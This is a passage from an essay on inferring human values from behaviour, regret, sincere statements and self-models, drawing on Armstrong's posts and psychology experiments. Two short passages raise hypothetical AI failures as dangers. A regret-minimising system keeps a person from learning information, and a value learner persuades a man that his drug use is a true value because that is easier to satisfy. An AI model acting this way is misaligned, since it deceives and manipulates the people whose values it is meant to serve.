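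Kosoy's test gives a plausible result for Ruth and her table. The table's history records a search through branches, and recovering her train of thought from it would require doing most of her thinking again.

*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) also relies on intermediate steps. It defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of how a computation unfolds, so programs written differently can express the same algorithm.

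Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, measures how far apart two equivalent programs are instead of classifying them as same or different. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and no rule may change what *any* program computes. The distance depends on the most complicated rule in the chain, and the chain is chosen to make the distance as small as possible.

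This bears on the argument that harmless replacements can't add up to a change in values. Someone might try to reach any equivalent program gradually, by writing it letter by letter into an inactive part of the old program and then flipping a switch to activate it. But a rule that flips such switches isn't safe in general, because in other programs the inactive part may compute something different.

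Doubrovinski proves that, for any limit on how complicated the rewriting rules may be, the rules can't reach some equivalent programs. Only finitely many rules fall below the limit, so a computer could list every program they can reach, but no computer can list all the programs that compute a given function. The rewriting argument therefore can't establish algorithmic equivalence in general. Rewriting may still connect Ruth to something very like her table, because storing results in advance is an ordinary optimisation.

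Distance between programs is also a poor measure of how much their values differ. A simple rule that rewrites "x > 0.5" as "1 − x < 0.5" turns one poker program into the other, so the two programs are close together, even though Armstrong wanted to allow that one Alice is trying to win and the other to lose.

Blass and colleagues give a reason to doubt that there is a sharp line between thinking and looking up. One of their programs reaches its answer by asking six yes-or-no questions, choosing each based on the answers so far. The full tree of possible questions contains 63. A second program asks all 63 first, then finds the combination of answers in a table with 2^63 (about nine billion billion) rows. A series of intermediate programs connects these two seemingly different algorithms. Each asks the first k questions together, uses a table with 2^k rows, and then continues one question at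 a time. Moving from k to k + 1 seems like a minor change in bookkeeping, but 62 such changes turn the first program into the second.

If Ruth's decisions had this form, we could turn her into a lookup table in small steps, and it would be hard to say at which step she stopped valuing courtesy. A vague boundary can still separate clear cases, such as a full head of hair and a bald one, but it gives a value learner no rule for the cases in between.

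Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on what somebody wants to do with them. For example, someone programming a small device may care about differences in memory use that don't matter on a large computer. Someone who wants to infer values needs a relation that groups procedures together only when they have the same values. We can't choose that relation unless we already have a view about which features of a procedure matter to its values, which is another normative assumption.

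### Pictures, descriptions and preferences

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people imagine things with picture-like or sentence-like representations. In 1978 John Anderson argued that behaviour alone couldn't settle the question, because a theory of one kind can make the same predictions as a theory of the other if the mental processes it proposes make up for the difference in representation.

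A simple version of the argument goes like this. Suppose that a mind encodes what it sees with a function E, transforms the result with T, and produces an answer with D, so that its output for input x is D(T(E(x))). Now let f be any reversible translation from the first kind of representation into another, such as from pictures into lists of coordinates. Define

E* = fE, T* = fTf⁻¹, D* = Df⁻¹,

where the functions on the right apply from right to left. The second mind then gives the same output:

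D*T*E* = Df⁻¹ · fTf⁻¹ · fE = DTE.

Each translation cancels the one before it. If the first mind rotates a picture of an arrow from pointing up to pointing right, the second changes the coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and both report that the arrow points right. Anderson concluded that only decisive physiological evidence could show which kind of representation people use.

Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that matching outputs is too weak a test of a psychological theory. A theory should also explain how a person gets from input to output, and a model that copies another theory's predictions by translating them isn't necessarily as good an explanation. Taken literally, T* turns the coordinates back into a picture, rotates the picture, and translates it again. The second mind would then still use pictures, with extra work added. If it rotates the coordinates directly, somebody has to explain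 how, and that explanation may predict different intermediate steps. Pylyshyn wanted psychologists to aim for a stronger equivalence, in which a model follows the same steps as the person.

Anderson's problem may be less serious for values than it looks. It hardly matters whether Ruth pictures the rude seller or describes him to herself, if the picture and the description affect her decision in the same way. The two poker programs differ by this kind of translation, f(p) = 1 − p. But Paul's price depends on an expectation about the chocolate that Ruth doesn't have, so the difference between them isn't a translation.

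Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* presents a harder case, in which two theories agree about the whole mechanism but disagree about which part of it is the preference. A diner choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant leans slightly towards the eggplant. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and she starts to lean towards the Xi'an noodles. Experiments have documented many reversals of this kind. They look irrational, because an option she isn't going to choose shouldn't change which of the other two she prefers.

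In a theory by Howes and colleagues (2016), the diner has a fixed and consistent ranking that she can consult only through noisy samples. Seeing that the Xi'an noodles easily beat the Lanzhou noodles gives her a hint that the Xi'an noodles are quite good. On this account, the third dish improves her knowledge of her preferences without changing them.

The rival theory adapts Icard's (2016) idea about degrees of belief. On this theory, her preference is her *disposition to draw samples*, and no hidden ranking counts as what she really prefers. Aronowitz borrows Icard's comparison with a Galton box, in which balls drop through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve. The box reliably produces the curve without containing any representation of it.

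Aronowitz sets up the two theories so that they take the same inputs, do the same calculations and produce the same choices. They differ only in what they call a "preference". That difference would matter to a system ordering for the diner from the original two-dish menu. If her preference is a hidden ranking that puts the Xi'an noodles first, the system should probably order those. If her preference is her disposition in front of that menu, it should order the eggplant.

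Aronowitz doubts that brain research alone could settle this. If researchers found a tidy ranking in the diner's brain, the dispositional theory would look needlessly complicated. But if they found none, the hidden-ranking theory could survive, because nothing in decision theory specifies how a brain has to store a ranking. Simplicity helps to choose between the theories only in extreme cases. A hidden ranking better explains someone whose choices hardly ever vary, and a disposition better explains someone very erratic, but most people seem to be somewhere in between. She suggests that the missing constraints will have to be partly normative, and might concern efficiency, partial coherence or how an agent learns.

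Her example shows that the middle position is incomplete. We can use it to distinguish Ruth from her table and from Paul, but not to choose between the two accounts of the diner, who has only one causal structure. Someone still has to decide which part of that structure a system should serve.

### A method for humans only

Block's table, H′ and the non-human Alice have all been counterexamples to extensional methods, and none of them is an actual person. A value learner for people doesn't have to be right about them. Let D be the set of decision procedures that actual people use, and let V(A) be the values of a person who uses procedure A. Suppose that no two people share a policy but differ in their values:

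for all A and B in D, A ~ B implies V(A) = V(B).

Then some extensional method is right about everybody. For each policy that a person has, let g return that person's values. If several people have the same policy, our supposition guarantees that they also have the same values, so g always returns a single answer. The method would be wrong about Ruth's table, but we would never need to use it on a table. Algorithmic equivalence could therefore be false as a principle and still be safe to rely on for people.

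The supposition is very probably true, but for an uninteresting reason. Two people with the same policy would have to give the same answer to every question in every situation, including questions about their names and childhoods, and even identical twins don't come close to doing that.

Unfortunately, this makes g easy to define but useless in practice. It could be another lookup table, one that pairs each person's policy with that person's values, and nobody could fill it in without already knowing what everyone values. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem also still applies, since we can't tell from a policy which g is right.

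A usable method has to infer new people's values from a small sample of their behaviour, by generalising from people whose values are already known. This requires the much stronger assumption that people who behave alike *in the situations the system has observed* have similar values. If the system has observed only what people offer for chocolate, Ruth and Paul are a counterexample.

Similarities in how people's minds work could make the stronger supposition more plausible. *Three anchorings* suggests that people agree about who is being irrational because they use similar internal models. If so, the same pattern of behaviour may usually have the same kind of cause. Researchers could study how some volunteers reason, learn which patterns go with which motives, and then judge everyone else by behaviour alone. This method would be extensional, even though researchers would have used internal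 models to choose it.

The evidence for this is thin, because people might judge others alike without making their own decisions in the same way. A method that researchers have tested on people today also may not work for people whose minds work differently, perhaps after an injury. If Ruth had an implant that stored her most common replies so that she didn't have to think about them, she would be slightly less like the people on whom researchers had tested the method.

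## Regret, surprise and sincere statements

Ruth and Paul both offer a rude seller £1.50 for a bar of chocolate, but they may differ in whether they later regret not paying more. Suppose the seller won't take less than £1.80, so both walk away, and that evening a friend gives each of them an identical bar. Paul's bad mood had led him to expect the chocolate to be worth only £1.50 to him. He finds that it is worth £2 and wishes he had paid the £1.80. Ruth had expected it to be worth £2 but took off 50p for the unpleasant exchange. Buying the bar for £1.80 would have left her 30p worse off, so she doesn't regret walking away.

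A value learner that watched them that evening could conclude, without examining their internal decision models, that Paul's low offer was a mistake and that Ruth's reflected a preference. It would then pay polite sellers extra when buying for Ruth but not for Paul.

### Regret as a prediction error

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong compares regret to *temporal-difference learning*, a technique in which a machine learns to predict rewards from the gaps between what it expected and what it got. The machine keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it will receive from situation s onwards. Suppose it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, it calculates

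error = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and uses the error to correct its estimate:

new V(s) = V(s) + η × error.

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to the estimate. Let s be the prospect of eating the rude seller's chocolate, which Paul values at V(s) = £1.50. Eating it gives him r = £2 and no further reward follows, so V(s′) = 0 and the error is +£0.50. If η = 0.2, his estimate rises to £1.60, and to £1.68 after a second bar.

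An observer can't see V(s), but can see Paul's offers to rude sellers rise while Ruth's stay at £1.50. If Paul's offers never rise, even after the chocolate has surprised him many times, his mood is probably distorting each new forecast, and more experience won't correct the error.

Surprise and regret provide different information. Someone who says "I didn't expect them to move to France" reveals what she expected but not whether she is pleased. A temporal-difference error measures reward, so its sign shows whether the outcome was better or worse than the machine expected. Regret also involves comparing the outcome with that of another action. The taste of the chocolate pleasantly surprises Paul, but he feels regret only when he thinks of the bar he didn't buy.

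### When a good decision turns out badly

Suppose Alice, the poker player with four tens, wants only money, and Bob acts just as confidently whatever he holds. She therefore learns nothing from his manner, and her chance of winning is 989/990. The pot is £100 and a call costs £20, so calling gains her about £99.88 on average, while folding gains her nothing. She calls, Bob turns over the only two cards that beat her, and she groans that she should have folded.

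If a system treats her regret as a sign of a mistake, it will advise her to fold four tens in future. Her regret suggests that she wanted to win, so it is good evidence about her reward function, but it is bad evidence about her planner. To avoid the error, the system has to judge her call by what she knew when she made it. It could ask whether she would call again without seeing Bob's cards, but then it would be relying on what she says as well as on her regret.

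A reader of Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* imagined someone with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice she makes, so we could learn nothing about her preferences from her regret. Armstrong warned that we need to balance regret against other assumptions, because otherwise we might create a regret-minimiser. Such a system could spare Alice regret by keeping her from finding out what Bob was holding.

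### A sword or an iPhone

*Normative assumptions* also contains a small model of how regret narrows down the possible reward functions. A person has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says that she is happy or unhappy with the gift. She says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. Her reward function has four parts:

- α is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone;
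- β is how much she values saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift;
- γ is an additional reward for saying "happy" when she has the sword;
- δ is an additional reward for saying "happy" when she has the iPhone.

If she is fully rational, her words show that

β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.

α appears in neither condition. She didn't choose the gift, and in the model her remarks are actions that she may enjoy for their own sake, so they don't show which gift she prefers. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that regret carries true information about reward. This gives α ≥ 0, so she values the sword at least as much as the iPhone.

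The assumption about regret doesn't establish that she is rational. A fully anti-rational person could also want the sword and want to lie about it, but tell the truth because she acts against her own goals. To rule this out, Armstrong lets her influence which gift she gets. She looks rational if she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, and anti-rational if she tries to avoid it and then says she wanted it. Someone could still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about speaking, or the reverse, but such mixed planners are more complicated. A preference for simplicity, which didn't help with behaviour alone, therefore becomes useful with the assumption about regret, especially over many repetitions.

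We can also use the gifts to see what an extensional method has to ignore. Here are two programs that produce the same remarks:

```
compare(gift):
    value    = 10 for a sword, 4 for an iPhone
    expected = 7
    if value < expected: return "unhappy"
    else: return "happy"

recite(gift):
    if gift is an iPhone: return "unhappy"
    else: return "happy"
```

The first program compares the gift with the average of the two possible values. The second outputs complaints about iPhones without ranking the gifts or forming any expectation. Because the two programs behave identically, an extensional rule about regret must assign both a preference for the sword. It must also treat a stoic who feels regret, but never shows it or acts on it, like someone who feels none.

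Armstrong's wording blurs this point because his assumption concerns "feelings and expressions of regret", and feelings are internal states while expressions are outputs. If the assumption covers only regret that somebody feels, it doesn't apply to the second program, and it no longer respects algorithmic equivalence. Armstrong acknowledged that he had skipped over the distinction and suggested looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

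### A lie detector for values

People's statements can be more specific than regret. "I want chocolate now" is about a reward function, "I'm irrational around them" is about a planner, and "the second prize is actually better" compares two outcomes. In the gift example, a system that trusts such remarks only in certain settings might discount what a person says when thanking a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the iPhone.

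Armstrong's post *Using lying to detect human values* proposes training a lie detector to find the sincere remarks. Grimaces and hesitation often reveal that someone is claiming values she doesn't have. If nobody can ever check another person's values, she has no reason to be nervous. Armstrong's explanation for the nervousness is that people's self-models make their values feel like facts, so lying about them triggers the same responses as lying about facts.

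The proposal is to train a system to detect lies about factual matters, where researchers know the truth, then run it on a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences and learn from those that seem sincere. As long as the detector uses only words, voices and faces, it respects algorithmic equivalence. The normative assumption is that lies about facts resemble lies about values.

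An experiment gives this assumption some support. In *The ability to detect deceit generalizes across different types of high-stake lies* (1997), 48 observers watched men who might be lying about a mock theft and others who might be lying about their opinions. Observers who were better at detecting one kind of lie tended to be better at detecting the other. The researchers thought that the observers were probably responding to signs of emotion that give liars away when the stakes are high. If so, the result may not carry over to relaxed people with little to lose, whom Armstrong expects to be honest.

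The evidence from written statements goes against the assumption. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, in two sizes, on true and false statements about 2,500 opinions on topics such as abortion, 5,506 memories, and 1,640 plans. In one test, the model learned from memories and plans and then judged opinions. This is close to Armstrong's proposal, though an opinion about abortion is only one kind of value statement.

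| What the model learned from | Accuracy on opinions, smaller model | Accuracy on opinions, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Memories and plans | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Opinions | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| All three kinds | 79.0% | 82.7% |

Half of the opinions were lies, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. One reason for the failure is that some signs of lying about memories are signs of sincerity in opinions. True memories used more concrete words than false ones, but false opinions used more concrete words than true ones, perhaps because people who really hold a view weigh abstract considerations. Loconte and colleagues mention an experiment in which people detected lies with 59 to 79 per cent accuracy using only the best clue, such as how detailed a story was. Judges who applied that rule to opinions might mistake liars for sincere people.

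The models were small and had no access to faces or voices, so a better detector might do what these couldn't. The high scores in the other two rows show that a system can learn to spot insincere opinions if it trains on labelled ones. But researchers can label an opinion as a lie only because they asked the participant to argue for a view she didn't hold, and they learn which views she holds by asking her. Armstrong wanted to train on facts to avoid depending on such labels.

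High accuracy in detecting lies may not last even when the topic stays the same. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) correctly classified more than 80 per cent of people as honest or lying from what they wrote about their weekend plans. In a second experiment with new participants, accuracy fell to 63 per cent. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that commonly cited linguistic signs of lying had almost no correlation with deception in three collections of arguments in German and English.

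That work defines deception as a mismatch between what people claim and what they believe, whether or not the claim is true. By this definition, even a perfect lie detector would establish only that a person *believes* she has the values she claims. A reader raised this objection to Armstrong's proposal, saying that in their experience, people who claim values they obviously lack are seldom lying. They sincerely think of themselves as kind people who love animals, and don't notice how often they act otherwise. Another reader thought the statement "I value animals" was nearly worthless, and that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative.

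### Are people more honest with computers?

A system could rely on settings in which people have little reason to lie, instead of looking for signs of lying. Armstrong's example of a relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer has some experimental support. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 people to talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about things like how well they slept. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in another room was watching and controlling it. In each group, a computer controlled it for some people and a person did for others.

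The researchers excluded some participants, including those who didn't believe what they had heard about the interviewer, which left 77 in each group (154 in total). Those who thought they were talking to a computer scored lower on a questionnaire about fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire about *impression management*, the attempt to make others think well of you (56.3 against 59.8), though this difference was only just statistically significant. Who actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either score. The impression management questionnaire included the item "I never regret my decisions", so a person who denies regrets may just be trying to look good.

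A third score, for self-deception, showed no significant difference. Gratch and colleagues expected this, since feeling anonymous should make people more honest with others but not necessarily with themselves. A private conversation with a computer therefore may not help with the sincere animal lover. The experiment also measured only how people felt about disclosing and didn't objectively measure what they disclosed. And the interviewer smiled, nodded and expressed sympathy, so it wasn't very impersonal.

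Reporting to a computer can make people less honest when they can profit from lying. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked people at home to flip a coin ten times and report the results, paying about two dollars for each success. Nobody could check an individual's flips, but about half of all flips should succeed. If people report a share c of their failures as successes (the cheating rate), the reported success rate is 50% + c × 50%. The online form and the voice call each have two success rates because the researchers ran those conditions twice.

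| How people reported their flips | Successes reported | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 53.5% and 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Written chat with a person | 55.9% | about 12% |
| Automated system with a recorded voice | 60.1% | about 20% |
| Online form | 62.0% and 61.3% | 23.4% |

In a second experiment, people could choose between the call and the form. For each extra success someone had claimed in an earlier round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. If a value learner lets people choose how to report, dishonest people may therefore choose the method that makes lying easiest.

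These results are consistent with the interview experiment. In both cases, people seem to care less about their image when they deal with a machine, so they have less reason to hide embarrassing facts or to avoid telling profitable lies. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews research that suggests the feeling of being observed also matters. People cheat less in front of a robot or an animated character that signals awareness of the situation than they do alone.

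Unlike a typical interviewer, a value learner acts on what people tell it, which can give them a reason to lie. Suppose one system shops for both Ruth and Paul out of a shared budget. Paul would get more of the money by exaggerating how much he enjoys chocolate, and he might be more comfortable exaggerating to a computer than to a person.

### What people tell chatbots

Several recent studies report that people talk openly to chatbots. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged. Participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) told a diary system about experiences they would normally have been uncomfortable sharing with other people, such as the death of a relative. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which included questions about crime and personal finances,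 most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one.

*Disclose with Care* (2026) treats this openness as a problem. Its experiment with 188 people found that they revealed too much to an interviewing chatbot, and gave away fewer identifying details when an AI tool helped them edit the transcript afterwards. According to the survey in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people are more comfortable telling a chatbot sensitive facts about their health than details that identify them. So people's willingness to confide depends partly on who might find out later, as well as on who is listening.

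*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found evidence for the opposite. The researchers asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation. Everyone read the same conversation, which ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose private information was 4.78 among people who imagined a doctor in the room, 4.23 among those who imagined a doctor typing, and 3.85 among those who imagined a chatbot. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people distrust machines when the stakes are high.

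The gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor wasn't statistically significant, so only the gap between the chatbot and the doctor in the room is clearly relevant to Armstrong's comparison. Many people who imagined the typing doctor thought they had been chatting with a machine. Nobody in this experiment disclosed anything, so the results may reflect people's attitudes to medical chatbots more than what they would tell one.

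Most of these studies measure how comfortable people are or how much they say, not whether they tell the truth. Someone may tell a chatbot a great deal about herself and get much of it wrong. Maréchal and colleagues did measure honesty, but only as an average over many people, and only because they knew how often coins land heads.

### Is the method circular?

Armstrong expects designers to rely on introspection to decide what counts as regret and when people are truthful. They would then be using people's internal models to build a system for finding people's internal models. This looks circular, but the method is still extensional because the designers introspect only about their own minds.

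A designer can avoid this circularity when people's statements are about facts. She might conclude from introspection that people are always more honest with a machine, but she could test this by asking people about coin flips, and the results would make her abandon her rule or limit it to embarrassing facts. She has no comparable test for values, so she has to assume that settings which make people honest about facts also make them honest about what they want. That assumption is plausible but could still be wrong, since the idea that lies about facts resemble lies about opinions also seemed plausible.

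Armstrong treats such an assumption as part of the *definition* of human values, as he did with people's ways of judging each other. Using it to prove that regret reveals values would be circular, but he uses it only to define values, so we can only ask whether we judge it a good definition. For regret, his answer in *Normative assumptions* is "kinda". One reader pointed out that this approach assumes there are no independent moral truths, which the post doesn't argue for.

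The problem with relying on a definition is that people can choose different ones. Suppose that Paul, when sober, always says he doesn't care about manners, but when drunk he says he would pay anything to avoid rude people. Armstrong would trust the sober statement, and notes that most people agree that drinking makes you less rational. But others believe that people are more honest when drunk, because they are worse at hiding what they think. "Believe him when he's sober" and "believe him when he's drunk" are both extensional rules, and both fit everything Paul will ever do. But the first implies that the system should save his money, and the second that it should spend it on polite sellers.

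To choose between such rules, Armstrong suggests asking people "meta-questions", such as whether the regret someone expressed in a certain situation was likely to be genuine. The designers then assume that the answers are correct. This replaces many separate assumptions about particular situations with one general assumption about people's judgement.

Meta-questions also help with a technical problem. If people always expressed regret truthfully, the rule would be short, and a preference for simplicity could then be enough to separate people's errors from their values. But a rule that regret is truthful "depending on the context" needs a long description of which contexts count. Without that description, the system still can't distinguish complicated errors from complicated values.

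Even if everyone agreed about the settings, a person could make conflicting statements in the same setting. A reader of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his full preferences, though the experience of taking it stays the same. He might tell the same computer in January that heroin is part of a good life for him and in June that it is only an addiction, and be sober, relaxed and sincere both times.

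## An agent that models its own values

When the philosopher calls heroin only an addiction, he is describing his self-model, his picture of what he values and where he goes wrong. In the second part of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong proposed using such self-models to define a person's values. He had earlier called anchoring a bias because of the internal structure of a toy model of a buyer, and he wanted a less ad hoc reason.

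### A buyer who leaves out the number

Armstrong kept the same buyer and pricing rule, but now she can also predict her own behaviour, which she needs to do to make long-term plans. Her prediction leaves out the random number n:

predicted price = V

actual price = ¾V + ¼n

Suppose she values a keyboard at V = 20. In the morning, she expects to offer $20 that afternoon but, as before, she offers $35 if she hears the number 80 and $17 if she hears 8. Her prediction is wrong by

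actual price − predicted price = ¼(n − V),

which is $15 in the first case and −$3 in the second. This error is exactly the pull of the anchor. A value learner that knows her prediction, and takes it as her valuation, doesn't need to know how much weight she gives the number or which of her modules receives it.

Armstrong thought we could justifiably treat her self-model as the correct model of her values, and so dismiss the number's effect as a bias. But she might have left the number out of her self-model because she doesn't care about it, or because she has never noticed that it affects her. The woman who always enjoys chocolate more when it has nuts, but has never noticed why, would also make a wrong prediction, and calling her enjoyment a bias would be a mistake.

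Armstrong's next version of the buyer helps with this. She now knows about the effect on some occasions but not on others, and she has an extra choice. She can block her later self from seeing the number, or she can do nothing. If V = 20 and the number would be 80, and if she offers V when she sees no number, this happens:

| Does she know about the effect? | What she does | What she later offers |
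|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blocks the number | $20 |
| No | Nothing | $35 |

Whenever the buyer knows that the number is influencing her, she prevents it. If somebody told the woman who likes nuts about them, though, she would probably start looking for bars that had them. Armstrong concluded that the buyer is opposing the anchoring effect in herself, which makes it very reasonable to call the effect a bias.

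A toy buyer who knew her own formula could correct for the number instead of hiding it, but real people might not be able to. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replications, lists two attempts to replicate research by Epley and Gilovich on whether warning people about anchoring changes its effect. It records one as a failure and the other as mixed, and both teams concluded that the warning made no clear difference.

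She could also be blocking the number just to save money. Suppose the numbers average 50. When V = 20, they raise her price by an average of ¼(50 − 20) = $7.50. But when V = 80, they lower it by an average of $7.50. A buyer who only wanted to spend less would then let the number through, while one who considered it a source of error would still block it.

An extensional method could use both her blocking, which is an action, and her prediction, which an observer could ask for. To determine when she knows about the anchoring effect, the method would need only something observable, such as her reading an article about it.

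Blocking an influence doesn't always show that it is a bias. Suppose a woman crosses the road to avoid a charity collector because she knows that if he asked for £5, she would feel sorry for him and give it. Like the buyer, she foresees an influence on her later self and prevents it. But her sympathy might be one of her values, and crossing the road might be the mistake. If we call the sympathy a bias, we favour the judgement she makes in advance over the one she would make when asked.

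### What the definition needs

Armstrong generalised from these examples, defining an agent's reward as the reward it models itself as having. He assumed that the agent has a model of which parts of its own behaviour come from values and which come from biases.

In the earlier notation, such a self-model contains a reward function R_M and a planner p_M. Together they predict a policy, p_M(R_M). Armstrong's definition says that

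R = R_M,

but it doesn't require the predicted policy to match the real one, π. The buyer's R_M is her true reward function by definition, while her p_M is wrong because it ignores n. This lets the definition separate what she wants from how she falls short of it.

Her self-model is wrong about her behaviour, so it may be wrong about her values too. If her values are facts that the self-model describes, well or badly, then it is only evidence of them, and a self-model that misses a $15 change in price could easily miss a fondness for nuts. Armstrong avoids this problem by making the self-model *constitutive* of her values, meaning that she has those values because she models herself as having them. Her self-model then can't be wrong about them, since there is nothing else for it to match.

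Under this definition, someone who sincerely thinks of himself as an animal lover but constantly acts otherwise would count as valuing animals and being very bad at acting on that value. That may be the right description of some such people, but the definition applies it to all of them, including those who are only flattering themselves.

A prediction also isn't enough to determine R_M. The impossibility theorem applies to a predicted policy as much as to a real one, so any reward function is compatible with the buyer's forecast of $20. Someone can predict that she will have a fourth drink tonight without wanting one. We can read V as a value only if the buyer regards it as what the keyboard is worth to her. To know whether she does, a value learner needs either structured white-box access to her self-model or a reason to believe what she says about it. If an agent has no self-model, as with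 Block's lookup table, the definition assigns it no reward.

The definition must also specify *when* to consult the self-model. If the buyer had just heard the number 60, she might have predicted ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 60 = $30. The definition would then make $30 her true valuation, although the extra $10 came from an anchor.

Experiments suggest that this could happen to people. In *What have I just done?*, Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015) asked participants about things they had just done, such as how many maths problems they had solved correctly or how many stairs they had climbed. Numerical anchors influenced their answers, even when the anchors were extreme and nonsensical. The experiments show that people's beliefs about themselves can be anchored too, although they tested judgements about behaviour rather than values.

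### The philosopher who never finishes deciding

The reader who proposed the heroin example broadly agreed with Armstrong that an agent should be able to make a decent effort to tell us which of its drives are values and which are biases or addictions. But people change their minds about this. The philosopher might do so after introspection, after a philosophical argument, or after studying scans of his own brain, and he may never know when he has finished. Under Armstrong's definition, whether he values heroin would change each time he changed his mind.

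A natural solution is to use the self-model he would settle on after thinking about it for a very long time. The reader suggested this but saw that it might not work either, because his thinking might never settle, or there might be no fact about whether some of his drives are values or biases.

Armstrong replied that changes of opinion were one of the major issues, and connected them to "rigged" and "influenceable" learning processes, in which a learner can affect what it will learn. The definition makes this a serious danger, because if the philosopher's reward function is whatever he models himself as having, a system can change it by changing his mind. A system that found heroin much easier to provide than a satisfying career could simplify its task by persuading him that his view in January was right.

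Armstrong did not think there is always a fact to find. He thought the matter "fundamentally indeterminate in principle", but that we can make some good judgements in practice. Anchoring may be a case where we can. If he is right that almost everyone would call the effect of a random number a bias, it will rarely matter whose self-model a system consults, or when. With heroin it matters a great deal, and the definition gives no way to choose between the self-model in January and the one in June.

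### Judging oneself and judging others

People seem able to work out what others want by watching them. In 2019, Armstrong considered this as an objection to the impossibility theorem. One person, H, watches another, K, and estimates what K wants. K often agrees with the estimate, and H can use it to predict what K will do next. H has apparently inferred K's preferences from behaviour, which is impossible under the theorem without further assumptions.

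Armstrong's explanation was that people have an *empathy module*, E, which estimates preferences, and a prediction module, which uses those estimates to predict behaviour. He thought evolution was too "lazy" to make these modules vary much from person to person. Let h_K be K's behaviour in typical circumstances. Two observers, H and J, will then reach similar conclusions about it:

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K).

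People also apply the module to themselves, but with better information, because K has privileged access to his own deliberations. If ȟ_K is this internal history, then

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K).

So other people get approximate access to K's internal models by watching him. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because E contains the assumptions that are necessary according to the theorem. H doesn't notice these assumptions because everyone H knows makes the same ones.

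Programmers rely on E too. In Armstrong's example, a programmer builds a clickbait detector by collecting sample articles and adjusting the system until its classifications look right. To choose the samples, she has to judge which articles people would click on without really wanting to read them. This works if others share her judgement, but Armstrong expected such systems to do badly in unfamiliar situations, because E only works well in typical ones. E also varies somewhat between people and cultures.

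Armstrong's account explains why K and H agree, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If everyone's module makes the same mistake, K will confirm H's wrong estimate. The forum post *The limits of introspection* uses a similar parallel to reach a gloomier conclusion, suggesting that we make up goals and preferences as we go along, both for other people and for ourselves.

Psychologists can test whether K's privileged access makes any difference by asking him and an outsider to explain one of his choices and comparing their accuracy. If K does no better, he may be judging himself as an outsider would.

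### Stockings, detergents and a teacher's accent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop were shown four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

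In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Memorising pairs like this raised the average frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

People were also poor at reporting how much an anchor had influenced them. Sixty students guessed how the average student had behaved in three experiments, and some of them first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done. This anchor had a huge effect on some guesses and none on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time.

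Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would *plausibly* cause a reaction like theirs. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a job applicant's file and judge her in four ways. Five details in the file varied, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who hadn't read the file guessed how such details would affect someone's judgements. The table gives the correlations.

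| Judgement of the applicant | Women's reports and the true effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were right about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers (0.98). About the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report isn't evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

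Nisbett and Wilson admitted that for these experiments they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The job-applicant experiment compared average reports with average effects, so a woman with unusual reactions could have been right about herself and still made the group look inaccurate. Critics also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of this experiment found clear evidence that the women had some access to their mental processes.

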